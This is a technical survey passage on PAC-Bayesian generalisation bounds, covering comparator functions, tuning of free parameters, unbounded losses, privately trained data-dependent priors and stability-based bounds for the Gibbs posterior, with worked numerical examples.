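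| Bound | Empirical risk 0 | Empirical risk 0.02 | Empirical risk 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 0.065 | 0.085 | 0.265 |
| Quadratic | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.267 |
| Catoni, λ = n | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.298 |
| Binary KL | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.255 |

At an empirical risk of 0.02, the square-root bound allows a gap of 0.065, while the binary KL bound allows 0.024. The square-root bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 for the loss on each example, the largest possible for a loss between 0 and 1. A predictor that errs 4% of the time has a standard deviation of only about 0.2, so its empirical risk fluctuates much less than the square-root bound allows for.

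The quadratic bound has most of this advantage at low error rates and loses it at higher ones. It is tighter than the square-root bound only when its value is below 0.25, where the two versions of Pinsker's inequality cross. The binary KL bound is never looser than either, because both come from weakening it.

Catoni's bound does well in the middle column because λ = n happens to suit an empirical risk of 0.02. The best λ for that risk is about 48,000, which gives a limit of 0.0437. With λ = 6,000, the limit would be 0.109, which is worse than the square-root bound's.

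The dependence on λ disappears in a result of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues. They prove that Catoni's bound holds for all λ at once if ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2√n/δ). The proof uses the identity

kl(q,p) = sup_λ { −λq/n − ln( 1 − p(1 − e^{−λ/n}) ) }

where each expression in braces is Catoni's function divided by n. The binary KL bound is thus the same as Catoni's bound with the best λ for the sample in hand, at a cost of ln(2√n). In the example, this cost raises the limit from 0.0437 to 0.0439.

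Simpler bounds follow from the same identity. One is L(Q) ≤ 1.39 L̂(Q,S) + 2κ, which gives 0.045 in the example and needs no root-finding. Another is L̂ + κ + √(2L̂κ), which is never larger than the quadratic bound and gives 0.047.

### The best comparator

For bounded losses, the binary KL does better than the alternatives above. In *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, Hellström and Guedj (2023) asked which convex comparator is best in general, including for unbounded losses.

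Their main assumption is that a known family of distributions dominates the loss. For every possible risk p, the family contains a distribution P_p with mean p. Its cumulant-generating function is Ψ_p(t) = ln E exp(tx) for x drawn from P_p, which summarises how far x strays from its mean. The assumption is that each hypothesis h satisfies

ln E_z exp(tℓ(h,z)) ≤ Ψ_{L(h)}(t)

for all t in a given range. They also assume independent examples and a fixed prior, and consider comparators C(q,p) of the empirical risk q and true risk p for which the dominating family gives an upper limit on ξ. This covers all the comparators they know of in the literature.

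The best comparator is the convex conjugate of the cumulant-generating function, also called the Cramér function:

Ψ*_p(q) = sup_t { tq − Ψ_p(t) }

The reason is that a convex function lies above its tangents. Let Υ be the largest value over p of E exp(nC(x̄,p)), where x̄ is the average of n independent draws from P_p. For fixed p, take the tangent to C at some q, with slope t. Replacing C by its tangent can only lower the expectation, so

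Υ ≥ exp( n [ C(q,p) − tq + Ψ_p(t) ] )

Rearranging gives C(q,p) − (ln Υ)/n ≤ tq − Ψ_p(t) ≤ Ψ*_p(q). After subtracting the cost of its own moment, no comparator exceeds the conjugate. The inequality

Ψ*_{L(Q)}( L̂(Q,S) ) ≤ [ KL(Q,π) + ln(1/δ) ] / n

would therefore be at least as tight as every bound from this template.

Hellström and Guedj prove the corresponding inequality for bounds on the average over samples, which have no confidence term, so the conjugate is optimal for those bounds. The two risks are constants in that case, and one can choose t to suit them. For high-probability bounds, the best t depends on the sample, and nobody has proved the displayed inequality. The valid version has an extra term, which is why Hellström and Guedj call the comparator near-optimal in this case. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) had already reached this conclusion for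 bounded losses.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the dominating distribution is Bernoulli with mean p. Then Ψ_p(t) = ln(1 − p + pe^t), and its conjugate is kl(q,p). Fixing t = −λ/n gives Catoni's function.

A loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if a Gaussian with standard deviation σ dominates it. The Gaussian's conjugate is (q−p)²/(2σ²), which leads to a square-root bound. Every loss between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, which gives the comparator 2(q−p)². The square-root bound is thus the best available when we know only that the loss is sub-Gaussian. The binary KL bound also uses the fact that the loss stays between 0 and 1.

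The conjugate itself can have an infinite moment. For a Gaussian loss, n(L̂ − L)²/(2σ²) is half the square of a standard normal variable, and the expectation of its exponential diverges. Replacing n by n−1 reduces the moment to √n. This gives, for any sub-Gaussian loss,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q,S) + σ √( 2[KL(Q,π) + ln(√n/δ)] / (n−1) )

Hellström and Guedj also treat losses dominated by a Poisson or gamma distribution. For a gamma distribution with known shape k, the conjugate is k(q/p − 1 − ln(q/p)), which depends only on the ratio of the two risks. A comparator based on their difference fails because its moment grows without limit as the unknown true risk rises. Earlier bounds for such losses avoided this problem by requiring both parameters of the gamma distribution, and hence its mean, to be known.

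### Tuning a free parameter

Many bounds for sub-Gaussian and heavier-tailed losses use the simpler function F = λ(L(h) − L̂(h,S)). For a sub-Gaussian loss, ln ξ ≤ λ²σ²/(2n), and so

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q,S) + [ KL(Q,π) + ln(1/δ) ]/λ + λσ²/(2n)

The best λ grows with the square root of the divergence, which is unknown before training. With the numbers of the earlier example and σ = 1/2, the best λ is about 15,500, and the bound on the gap is 0.065. If the divergence turned out to be 5,000, this λ would give a bound of 0.355, while the best λ for that divergence would have given 0.204.

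One has to choose λ before seeing the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues name two papers on sub-Gaussian losses, from 2020 and 2021, that chose the best λ after seeing the data. Pradeep Banerjee and Guido Montúfar pointed out the error, and the 2020 bound was later corrected by its authors.

The usual remedy is a union bound over a grid of λ values fixed in advance. A grid from 1 to 60,000 in which each value is e times the last has twelve values, and the union bound adds ln 12 ≈ 2.5 to the divergence term. The nearest grid value may differ from the best λ by a factor of 1.65, which raises the limit on the gap by up to 13%. Steps of 10% require about 116 values and add 4.8, which is small compared with a divergence of 500, and the error in λ then raises the limit by only about 0.1%.

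A grid has two drawbacks in theoretical work. It does not give a clean formula, and its range must contain the best λ, which may have no explicit expression. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid this by dividing up the possible outcomes instead of the values of λ. They round the divergence up to a whole number k between 1 and n. For each k, the best λ can be fixed in advance, since k is then a constant. A union bound over the n cases costs ln n, and rounding up costs at most 1. For a sub-Gaussian loss, the result is

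L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q,S) + σ √( 2[KL(Q,π) + 1 + ln(n/δ)] / n )

for posteriors with a divergence of at most n. They consider larger divergences uninteresting because the bound then does not shrink as n grows. By giving larger values of k a smaller share of δ, they also obtain a version without this restriction and without ln n. It multiplies the divergence by 1.1, so it is worse in the example, where 10% of the divergence is 50 and ln n is 11.

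Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, dispense with the union bound by building the best λ into F. For each hypothesis, define

Λ_h(t) = ln E_z exp( t(L(h) − ℓ(h,z)) ) and Λ*_h(a) = sup_{t≥0} { ta − Λ_h(t) }

Here t plays the role of λ/n. By the classical Cramér–Chernoff inequality, the gap of a fixed hypothesis reaches a with probability at most exp(−nΛ*_h(a)). It follows that n times Λ*_h of the gap exceeds any c ≥ 0 with probability at most e^{−c}. The exponential of such a variable may have an infinite mean. With n−1 in place of n, however, the mean is at most n. The choice F = (n−1)Λ*_h(L(h) − L̂(h,S)) therefore has ξ ≤ n. With probability at least 1−δ, for all Q and all t at once,

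L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q,S) + [ KL(Q,π) + ln(n/δ) ]/(t(n−1)) + E_{h∼Q} Λ_h(t)/t

In the example with σ = 1/2, all these methods give almost the same bound on the true risk: 0.0847 for a lucky guess of λ, 0.0851 for the fine grid, 0.0854 for the PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bound and 0.0855 for rounding the divergence. Changing the comparator from the squared difference to the binary KL matters far more than the method of tuning.

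The PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bound has a different advantage, in that its last term is an average over the posterior. Instead of a single σ large enough for the worst hypothesis, Casado and colleagues can use a separate σ(h) for each, and only the posterior average of σ(h)² enters the bound. They illustrate the difference with InceptionV3 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The variance of the log-loss was 3.58 after standard training, 2.21 with a penalty on large weights, and 12.6 after training on random labels. A single σ would have to be large enough for the network trained on random labels, even if the posterior gave it no weight. But Λ_h depends on the unknown data distribution, so the theorem is an oracle bound, and computing a certificate from it requires a further assumption that limits Λ_h.

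### Losses without an upper limit

Squared error and log-loss have no upper limit, so no useful bound is possible without some assumption. Suppose a predictor's loss is a million on one example in a million and zero on the rest. Its true risk is 1, but 94% of samples of size 60,000 contain no such example, and on those samples its empirical risk is zero.

The assumption need not be as strong as sub-Gaussian tails. An upper limit on the true risk can fail only if the empirical risk is too low, and a nonnegative loss cannot fall far below its mean on any one example. Since e^{−x} ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, a nonnegative loss with second moment E ℓ² ≤ M satisfies

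E_S exp( λ(L(h) − L̂(h,S)) ) ≤ exp( λ²M/(2n) )

This is the sub-Gaussian limit with M in place of σ². In the example of the rare large loss, M is a million, so for a hypothesis fixed in advance and δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap is 10, which is valid but large.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give a bound of this kind that has no free parameter and estimates part of the second moment from the sample. The rest still has to be assumed, because the sample gives no information about losses it does not contain. The second moment can also be much larger than the variance. For example, a loss with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 has a second moment of 101 and a variance of 1. For this reason, some earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds use moments around the mean (*A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, 2024).

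Another approach lets the range of the loss depend on the hypothesis. Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Unleashed*, assume that ℓ(h,z) ≤ K(h) for every example z, where K is a known function. The loss as a whole may be unbounded, since K(h) can be arbitrarily large for some hypotheses. Hoeffding's lemma applies to each hypothesis separately, and averaging over the prior gives

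ξ ≤ E_{h∼π} exp( λ²K(h)²/(2n) )

Because the loss lies between 0 and K(h), the lemma in fact allows 8n in the denominator. The same kind of moment bound appears in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026), which studies losses such as squared error and cross-entropy.

This bound requires no knowledge of the data's tails, but the prior must give very little weight to hypotheses with a large range. Take linear regression with the absolute error |w·x − y|, where the inputs x have length at most b and the labels y have absolute value at most c. The error of w is then at most K(w) = b‖w‖ + c. With a Gaussian prior of width s centred at zero, the bound on ξ is finite only if s² < n/(λ²b²). At λ = √n, this means s < 1/b.

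The restriction can be severe. In a ten-dimensional experiment by Haddouche and colleagues, each input coordinate ranged from −10 to 10, so b was about 32 and λ = √n would require s below 0.032. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian of width 5, cut off at ±10. A posterior centred on weights of that size would diverge from the prior by about 10,000 per weight. A smaller λ permits a wider prior, but the bound then divides the divergence by a smaller number. They tried 9 or 17 values of λ and kept the one with the smallest bound, which requires a union bound that adds a penalty of 2.2 or 2.8. They believed this was the first numerical evaluation of PAC-Bayes bounds for an unbounded problem, and warned that the bound might not be tight.

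Haddouche and colleagues also cap the loss at a threshold τ, which makes ξ finite for any prior. The bound then applies to the capped loss, so to recover the true risk, one adds the posterior average of K(h), counting only hypotheses with K(h) ≥ τ. A low threshold reduces the exponential moment but increases this correction, and it also removes the differences between losses above τ. They consider softer alternatives to a hard cap, but leave open which gives the smallest bound.

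## Priors that depend on the training sample

The KL divergence is usually the largest term in a PAC-Bayesian bound. An analyst who fixes the prior before seeing any data has little idea where training will end, and Rivasplata and colleagues call such a prior "a wild guess" at the posterior. In the earlier Gaussian example, moving each of a million weights by a tenth of the prior's width added 5,000 to the KL divergence. A prior centred near the trained weights would avoid most of that increase.

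*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) points out that the theory allows the prior to depend on the data distribution, but the learner knows that distribution only through the sample. One solution is to train the prior on some of the examples and compute the bound on the rest. The alternative is to use all the examples for both, which requires a new way to bound the exponential moment ξ.

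### A prior that memorises the sample

An extreme case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that every label is a fair coin flip and that no input occurs twice. The prior puts all its weight on a hypothesis h_S that stores the n training labels and outputs 0 on every other input. The posterior equals the prior, so the KL divergence is zero.

This hypothesis has a training error of 0 and a true risk of one half. With F = n·kl(L̂,L), the value of F is n·kl(0,½) = n ln 2 on every sample, so ξ = 2ⁿ. The general inequality becomes

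kl(0, L(h_S)) ≤ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)/n

Since kl(0,p) = −ln(1−p), the upper bound on the true risk is 1 − ½δ^{1/n}. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 0.50015, which is valid but no better than guessing. Someone who mistakenly used the bound on ξ for fixed priors, ξ ≤ 2√n, would conclude that the true risk is at most 0.0008.

The limit 2√n depends on exchanging the two expectations. The exchange fails here because h_S changes with the sample, so ξ involves testing h_S only on the sample that determined it. On an independent second sample S′, h_S would get about half the labels wrong, and the limit would hold. How far ξ can exceed the limit therefore depends on how much the pair (S, π_S) differs from the pair (S′, π_S), in which the prior comes from other data.

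### Max-information

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced a measure of this difference in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Let Y be anything that an algorithm computes from the sample S, and let S′ be an independent sample of the same size. The γ-approximate max-information between S and Y is the smallest k such that, for every event E,

P((S,Y) ∈ E) ≤ e^k P((S′,Y) ∈ E) + γ

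For example, if k = 2.3 and γ = 0, no event is more than ten times as likely with the real sample as with an independent one.

Mutual information is more familiar, but it is too weak for this purpose because it is an average. One bit of max-information can at most double the probability of a one-in-a-million failure, whereas one bit of mutual information could raise it to about 2.5%, by a formula from Dwork and colleagues.

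Dziugaite and Roy use max-information to convert a bound for fixed priors into one for sample-dependent priors. For any fixed prior, the binary KL bound at confidence 1−δ′ fails for some posterior with probability at most δ′. The same is true if the prior comes from an independent sample S′. By the definition of max-information, the probability of failure with the prior π_S is then at most e^k δ′ + γ. To make this equal to δ, they set γ = δ/2 and δ′ = e^{−k}δ/2. The term ln(1/δ′) in the bound becomes ln(2/δ) + k, so with probability at least 1−δ, for all Q at once,

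kl( L̂(Q,S), L(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q,π_S) + ln(4√n/δ) + k ] / n

The only additional term is k + ln 2. Rivasplata and colleagues extend the argument to any function F for which an upper bound on ξ with fixed priors is known.

### The cost of a private prior

Differential privacy is a way to keep k small. Its original purpose is to publish results computed from personal data without revealing any one person's record. A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set B of outputs,

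P(A(S) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε P(A(S′) ∈ B)

With ε = 0.01, replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 1%. The memorising prior is not private for any ε, since changing one training label always changes its output.

Dwork and colleagues proved that an ε-differentially private algorithm run on n independent examples has γ-approximate max-information of at most nε²/2 + ε√((n/2) ln(2/γ)). With γ = δ/2, the private prior therefore adds

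nε²/2 + ε√( (n/2) ln(4/δ) )

to the numerator of the bound, besides ln 2.

Replacing one example changes the log-probability of a fixed output by at most ε. Replacing all n examples could change it by nε, but the effects of independent examples partly cancel, so it typically varies by only about ε√n. This explains the term of order ε√n. The other term, nε²/2, arises because the algorithm uses the sample to draw its output, which favours outputs that this sample makes likely.

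For 60,000 examples, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the privacy term is 3.0 + 3.6 = 6.6. In the earlier example with this sample size, an empirical risk of 0.02 and a divergence of 500 gave a limit of 0.044 on the true risk. If a private prior lowered the divergence to 100, the limit would be 0.030, including the privacy term. At ε = 0.1 the term is 336, which cancels most of that reduction. At ε = 1 it is about 30,400, and the limit would be 0.45 even with a divergence of zero.

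A smaller ε lowers the penalty for using a data-dependent prior but leaves the prior less informed about the task, which raises the divergence. Dziugaite and Roy find that the best ε is often much less than one. For a fixed ε, more data does not help with the main term of the penalty, nε²/2, because it grows in proportion to n.

The private output has to be the prior distribution itself. A Gaussian centred on a privately chosen point qualifies, because further computation on a private output cannot make it less private. Rivasplata and colleagues state a weaker condition, that the density ratio between π_S and π_{S′} is at most e^ε. This makes only a single draw from the prior private, and the prior as a whole may still reveal the sample. For instance, a Gibbs distribution reveals the training losses of all hypotheses up to a constant. The max-information limit for one draw therefore does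 not cover such a prior. The density-ratio condition does imply a cruder limit, also in their paper, that adds nε, which is 600 in the example instead of 6.6. For Gibbs priors, a separate stability argument gives a better result.

### Drawing the centre of the prior with SGLD

Dziugaite and Roy propose finding a good centre privately with a single draw from a Gibbs posterior. If the loss ranges over an interval of length Δ, replacing one example changes the training loss of any hypothesis by at most Δ/n. The weight exp(−βL̂(h,S)) then changes by a factor of at most e^{βΔ/n}, and so does the normalising constant. One draw is therefore 2βΔ/n-differentially private. Their experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, used 50,000 training images, a cross-entropy loss capped at 4 and β = 1,000. These values give ε = 0.16 and a main penalty of 640, or 0.013 per example.

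Exact draws from a Gibbs posterior over network weights are impractical, so they used SGLD. Under technical conditions, its output distribution converges to the Gibbs posterior, but this does not make the output private. Differential privacy limits the probability ratio for every event, however unlikely. Two distributions can be almost identical even if an event has probability zero under one and one in a billion under the other, which makes the ratio infinite. A long run of SGLD may therefore come very close to a private distribution without satisfying the definition.

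Dziugaite and Roy's solution requires only that the SGLD centre w be near some privately drawn centre w*. Let π_w and π_{w*} be Gaussian priors of width σ with these centres. The identity

KL(Q,π_{w*}) = KL(Q,π_w) + E_{v∼Q} ln (dπ_w/dπ_{w*})(v)

shows what using the wrong centre costs. If the squared distance between the centres is at most C, the last term is at most

C/(2σ²) + (√C/σ) · E_{v∼Q} ‖v − w‖/σ

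For a network with a million weights and a posterior about as wide as the prior, the average distance ‖v − w‖ is about 1,000σ. If the centres are a hundredth of σ apart, this adds about 10 to the divergence. For a Gibbs posterior, the paper bounds the average of ‖v − w‖/σ by √(2βΔ) + √(2/π), but this bound is correct only for a single weight. With d weights, the average is about √d even when the posterior equals the prior.

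The remaining difficulty is knowing how far apart the centres are. Dziugaite and Roy assume that SGLD can get as close as desired to the Gibbs posterior, but acknowledge that they cannot measure its convergence in practice. They never saw a bound fall below the test error, though they note that the bounds may have been too loose to reveal a problem.

In the MNIST experiment, a second run of SGLD at a higher β produced the posterior. At β = 3,000, the test error was 0.12 and the bound was 0.21. These were 0.07 and 0.35 at β = 30,000, and 0.06 and 0.65 at β = 100,000. As β increased, the test error fell but the bound rose, partly because the computed divergence was a large overestimate. Calculating the divergence requires the average of exp(−βL̂) under the prior, and random draws rarely include the low-loss weights that dominate this average.

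An older bound by Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor gave 0.26 at β = 3,000 and was vacuous at the higher values. Its prior is a Gibbs distribution based on the unknown true risk, and it replaces the divergence with a formula in β and n. Since the formula must also hold for random labels, the bound must become vacuous once β is large enough for the network to fit them. The private bound keeps the actual divergence, which can be smaller when the labels are real. On a synthetic task with 50 examples, the private bound stayed informative beyond the point where the network began to fit random labels.

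### Priors trained by private SGD

Practitioners who need privacy usually train with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In each step, the algorithm clips each example's gradient to length at most c, sums the gradients in the batch, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc, where σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping limits how much any example can affect a step, so the privacy guarantee applies to the actual training run, whether or not it converges.

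DP-SGD does not satisfy the strict definition above, however, but only relaxed versions. Approximate differential privacy adds a small probability ω to the right side of the definition. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, derive limits on max-information with explicit constants for these relaxed definitions. For approximate privacy and γ > nω, write γ₀ = γ − nω. Their limit is the smaller of nε and

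nε²/8 + ε√( (n/2) ln(1/γ₀) ) + c(ε) nω/γ₀

where c(ε) = e^{2ε} + ε − 1 + exp(√(32 ln(1/γ₀)/n)).

Even for strict privacy, where ω = 0, the main term is a quarter of the one in the 2018 bound. The improvement comes from a sharper analysis of how much each example can contribute. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) gave an earlier form of the private-prior bound, with a main term of 2nε². With 60,000 examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the penalty for using a private prior has fallen from 1,200 in that version to 336 in 2018 and 108 in 2026. Earlier work had shown that the order nε² is optimal, so further progress can only improve the constant.

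If γ is less than nω, no finite limit is possible. Lampert and colleagues prove this with an algorithm that usually outputs nothing, but with probability nω publishes a random training example. Each example has probability ω of being published, so the algorithm satisfies approximate privacy with ε = 0. A published example is always in the real sample, but has almost no chance of being in an independent one if there are many possible examples. With 60,000 examples and γ = 0.025, a finite limit therefore requires ω to be below about 4 in 10 million.

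Another relaxed definition, Rényi differential privacy, requires the Rényi divergence of some order α > 1 between the outputs on neighbouring samples to be at most ε. The corresponding limit has no minimum γ:

k ≤ v + 2√(v ln(2/γ)) + ln(2/γ)/(α−1), with v = (n/8) [ε + ln(8/γ)/(α−1)]²

A third result applies to DP-SGD when it uses each example only once, in T batches of size m. With ν = m/(4σ²),

k ≤ 4Tν + 2(ν + √(ν²+ν)) ln(1/γ) + 2√( (4ν²+2ν) T ln(1/γ) )

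The first term equals n/σ², so doubling σ reduces it to a quarter. For twelve batches of 5,000 images and σ = 10, it is 600. In the MNIST experiments, a sharper numerical version of the whole bound gave a max-information of 1,381.

Lampert and colleagues trained the centres of Gaussian priors with DP-SGD on all the training data and then optimised a Gaussian posterior on the same data. In the runs below, DP-SGD drew random batches over one or more epochs, and they calculated the max-information from the Rényi result. The bounds hold with 95% confidence and include a union bound over up to 100 combinations of training settings and ten prior widths.

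| Data | Weights in network | Bound, fixed prior | Training error, private prior | Bound, private prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 million | 0.325 | 0.144 | 0.233 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,946 | 0.738 | 0.534 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 million | vacuous | 0.629 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.2 million | vacuous | 0.648 | 0.757 |

On MNIST, the numerator of the bound was about 8,100 with the fixed prior, nearly all of it from the divergence. With the private prior it was about 1,500, of which 1,224 came from the max-information term, which accounts for the prior's dependence on the data, and only about 250 from the divergence. The posterior had a higher training error with the private prior (0.144 against 0.104), but the bound was still lower.

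Using the prior itself as the posterior makes the divergence zero. For the privately trained MNIST network, the guarantee then came from privacy alone, and the bound was 0.248 at a training error of 0.164.

The CIFAR-10 results guarantee little accuracy. The largest network has a certified error of at most 0.757, while guessing has an error of 0.9. Still, as far as Lampert and colleagues know, these are the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of this size obtained without compressing the network or setting data aside for the prior. They object to setting data aside because the resulting bound does not explain why the prior does not overfit its own training set. They also warn practitioners against using their results as a guide, and conclude that stronger privacy is a more promising way to guarantee generalisation than more data alone. More data can help indirectly, by allowing more noise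 for the same accuracy.

### Linear regression with squared loss

Privacy limits each example's influence without using the form of the loss. For linear regression, Rivasplata and colleagues instead calculate the exponential moment under the prior exactly for each sample. A hypothesis is a weight vector w with d entries, and its true risk is L(w) = ½E(w·x − y)².

Take F(w,S) = λ(L(w) − L̂(w,S)) and a Gaussian prior centred at zero with variance 1/(λρ) in each direction, where λ and ρ may depend on the sample. For a given sample, F is a quadratic function of w, so the average of exp F is a Gaussian integral:

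ln E_{w∼π_S} exp F(w,S) = λM(S) + ½ Σᵢ ln( ρ/(ρ − μᵢ) )

where M(S) = max_w { L(w) − L̂(w,S) − ρ‖w‖²/2 }

The μᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ − Σ̂, where Σ is the expected value of the matrix xxᵀ and Σ̂ is its average over the training inputs. A positive μᵢ means that the training inputs vary less than expected in some direction. An error in the weights along that direction increases the loss less on the sample than on new data. If ρ is not larger than every μᵢ, the prior gives too much weight to such errors and the moment is infinite.

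By the variational formula, for every Q,

L(Q) − L̂(Q,S) ≤ M(S) + KL(Q,π_S)/λ + (1/(2λ)) Σᵢ ln( ρ/(ρ − μᵢ) )

This inequality contains no δ. It holds on every sample for which ρ is large enough, because the proof does not average over samples or use Markov's inequality. Trying several values of λ and ρ therefore does not weaken the bound.

The published formula needs two corrections. It has a minimum where M(S) has a maximum, and the published bound then replaces this term with the smallest achievable true risk. Suppose that y = x exactly, with a single input whose mean square is 1 in the population but 0.5 in the sample. At w = 0, the true risk is 0.5 and the empirical risk is 0.25. If the posterior equals the prior and λ is very large, both distributions concentrate at zero and the gap between the two risks is 0.25. The published bound on this gap is close to zero because w = 1 has no error.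 With ρ = 2, M(S) is 1/3, and the corrected inequality holds.

The published formula also subtracts the eigenvalues of Σ̂ from those of Σ in order of size, instead of using the eigenvalues of Σ − Σ̂. If two inputs have variances of 2 and 1 in the population but 1 and 2 in the sample, these differences and the published correction are both zero. The true μᵢ are 1 and −1, so the moment is infinite for any ρ up to 1.

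A learner can compute the empirical risk and, for a Gaussian posterior, the KL divergence. But it needs the unknown matrix Σ to compute the μᵢ and to check that ρ is large enough. M(S) also depends on the population averages of yx and y². For sub-Gaussian inputs, the two sets of eigenvalues typically differ by order √(d/n), but using a bound of this kind requires an assumption about the data and again introduces a probability of failure. A numerical certificate would need a similar assumption about the labels to bound M(S).

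## Algorithms whose output distribution is stable

If an algorithm's output distribution Q_S serves as both prior and posterior, the density ratio is 1, and for a hypothesis h drawn from Q_S the general inequality reduces to F(h,S) ≤ ln(ξ/δ). The divergence term disappears, but the prior now depends on the sample as strongly as the algorithm does, so it remains to bound ξ. In 2024 Maurer found a short way to do this for algorithms whose output distribution changes little when one training example changes.

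### Bounding ξ through the log density

Suppose that the density of Q_S relative to a fixed measure π is

exp H(h,S) / Z(S), with Z(S) = ∫ exp H(h,S) dπ(h)

Maurer calls H a Hamiltonian, after the energy function in physics. For the Gibbs posterior, H is −βL̂(h,S). A designer could add other terms, such as a penalty on hypotheses that are slow to run. The measure π need not have total mass 1, so it can be ordinary volume in the space of weights.

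Write H_Q = H − ln Z for the log density, and let S′ be an independent sample. For each hypothesis, define

ψ_F(h) = ln E_S exp( F(h,S) + H_Q(h,S) − E_{S′} H_Q(h,S′) )

This quantity is large if the algorithm gives h extra weight on the samples where F is large. When F is a multiple of the generalisation gap, those are the samples on which h's empirical loss is well below its expected loss.

Maurer's basic result is that ln ξ is at most the largest value of ψ_F(h) over all hypotheses. The proof takes four lines:

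ξ = ∫ E_S exp( F(h,S) + H_Q(h,S) ) dπ(h)

= ∫ exp ψ_F(h) · exp( E_{S′} H_Q(h,S′) ) dπ(h)

≤ ∫ exp ψ_F(h) · E_{S′} exp H_Q(h,S′) dπ(h)

= E_{S′} E_{h∼Q_{S′}} exp ψ_F(h)

The first line exchanges the averages over samples and hypotheses, which is allowed because π is fixed, even though Q_S is not. The second line follows from the definition of ψ_F, and the third from Jensen's inequality. The last line is an average of exp ψ_F(h), so it cannot exceed the maximum of exp ψ_F(h).

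### From one example to the generalisation gap

Now suppose that replacing one example changes H(h,S) by at most c, for every hypothesis and every sample. The normaliser changes too. If T is a sample that differs from S in one example, then

Z(T)/Z(S) = E_{h∼Q_S} exp( H(h,T) − H(h,S) )

This average lies between e^{−c} and e^c, so ln Z also changes by at most c, and the log density H_Q by at most 2c. The change can reach 2c when the new example counts against h and in favour of the hypotheses that hold most of the weight.

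For a loss between 0 and 1, let F be λ(L(h) − L̂(h,S)). Replacing one example changes F by at most λ/n, and F + H_Q by at most λ/n + 2c. A standard result, the basis of McDiarmid's inequality, states that if replacing one of n independent examples changes f(S) by at most a, then ln E exp(f − E f) ≤ na²/8. For a fixed hypothesis, F has mean zero, so ψ_F(h) has exactly this form, and

ln ξ ≤ (n/8)(λ/n + 2c)² = λ²/(8n) + λc/2 + nc²/2

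Adding ln(1/δ) and dividing by λ gives

L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≤ λ/(8n) + c/2 + ( nc²/2 + ln(1/δ) )/λ

Everything in this expression is known in advance, so the best λ is available without a grid or a union bound. It gives c/2 + √(c²/4 + ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Since the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, with probability at least 1−δ over the sample and the draw of h,

L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≤ c + √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) )

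If the algorithm ignores the data, c is zero and the bound is Hoeffding's inequality for a hypothesis chosen in advance. For the memorising algorithm of the previous section, replacing one label moves all the weight to another hypothesis, so no finite c exists.

### The Gibbs posterior

Replacing one example changes L̂(h,S) by at most 1/n, so c = β/n for the Gibbs posterior. The bound becomes

L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≤ β/n + √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) )

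With n = 10,000, β = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.100 + 0.012 = 0.112, or 0.101 without the last simplification. It also limits how well the Gibbs posterior can fit noise. On random labels with ten classes, where the true risk is always 0.9, a hypothesis drawn at this β has a training error of at least 0.79 with probability 95%.

Rivasplata and colleagues had bounded ξ for the same distribution in 2020, in order to use it as a prior. With F = √n(L(h) − L̂(h,S)), their result is

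ln ξ ≤ 2(1 + 2β/√n) + ln(1 + √e)

Their argument compares the loss on a training example with the loss on a new one. Let x be the expected difference under a reweighted version of the Gibbs posterior. The KL divergence between the distributions before and after swapping the two examples is at most (1/√n + 2β/n)x. If two distributions have KL divergence K, their average losses differ by at most √(2K). Therefore x² ≤ 2(1/√n + 2β/n)x, and dividing by x gives x ≤ 2(1/√n + 2β/n).

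When the posterior equals the prior, the resulting bound on the gap is 4β/n + (2 + ln((1+√e)/δ))/√n. At the values above, this is 0.400 + 0.060 = 0.460, about four times Maurer's figure. Rivasplata and colleagues stated the bound for the average over the posterior, but the same ξ gives the same number for a single draw. Their published proof wrongly treats the reweighted distributions as having total mass 1 for every sample, when this is true only on average over samples. The bound still holds for the Gibbs posterior, because Maurer's bound is always smaller.

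A much simpler argument with a fixed prior gives a weaker result of the same kind. When losses are at most 1, the normaliser Z is at least e^{−β}, so the log density ratio of the Gibbs posterior to π never exceeds β. As Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, notes, the single-draw form then gives

kl( L̂(h,S), L(h) ) ≤ [ β + ln(2√n/δ) ]/n

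By Pinsker's inequality, the gap is at most of order √(β/n). This is 0.225 in the example, so using the stability of the distribution halves the bound.

### Functions with a scale for each hypothesis

Like the square-root bound, the bound so far allows for the largest possible variance of the loss. To take advantage of a hypothesis whose loss has a smaller variance v(h), Maurer uses a function in the style of Bernstein's inequality, a classical result that depends on the variance:

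F(h,S) = λ(h)(L(h) − L̂(h,S)) − [ λ(h)²/(1 − λ(h)/n) ] · v(h)/n

The scale λ(h) may differ between hypotheses without breaking the rule against choosing λ after seeing the data, because λ(h) depends on the hypothesis and its true variance but not on the sample. The subtracted term makes E_S exp 2F(h,S) at most 1 for every hypothesis.

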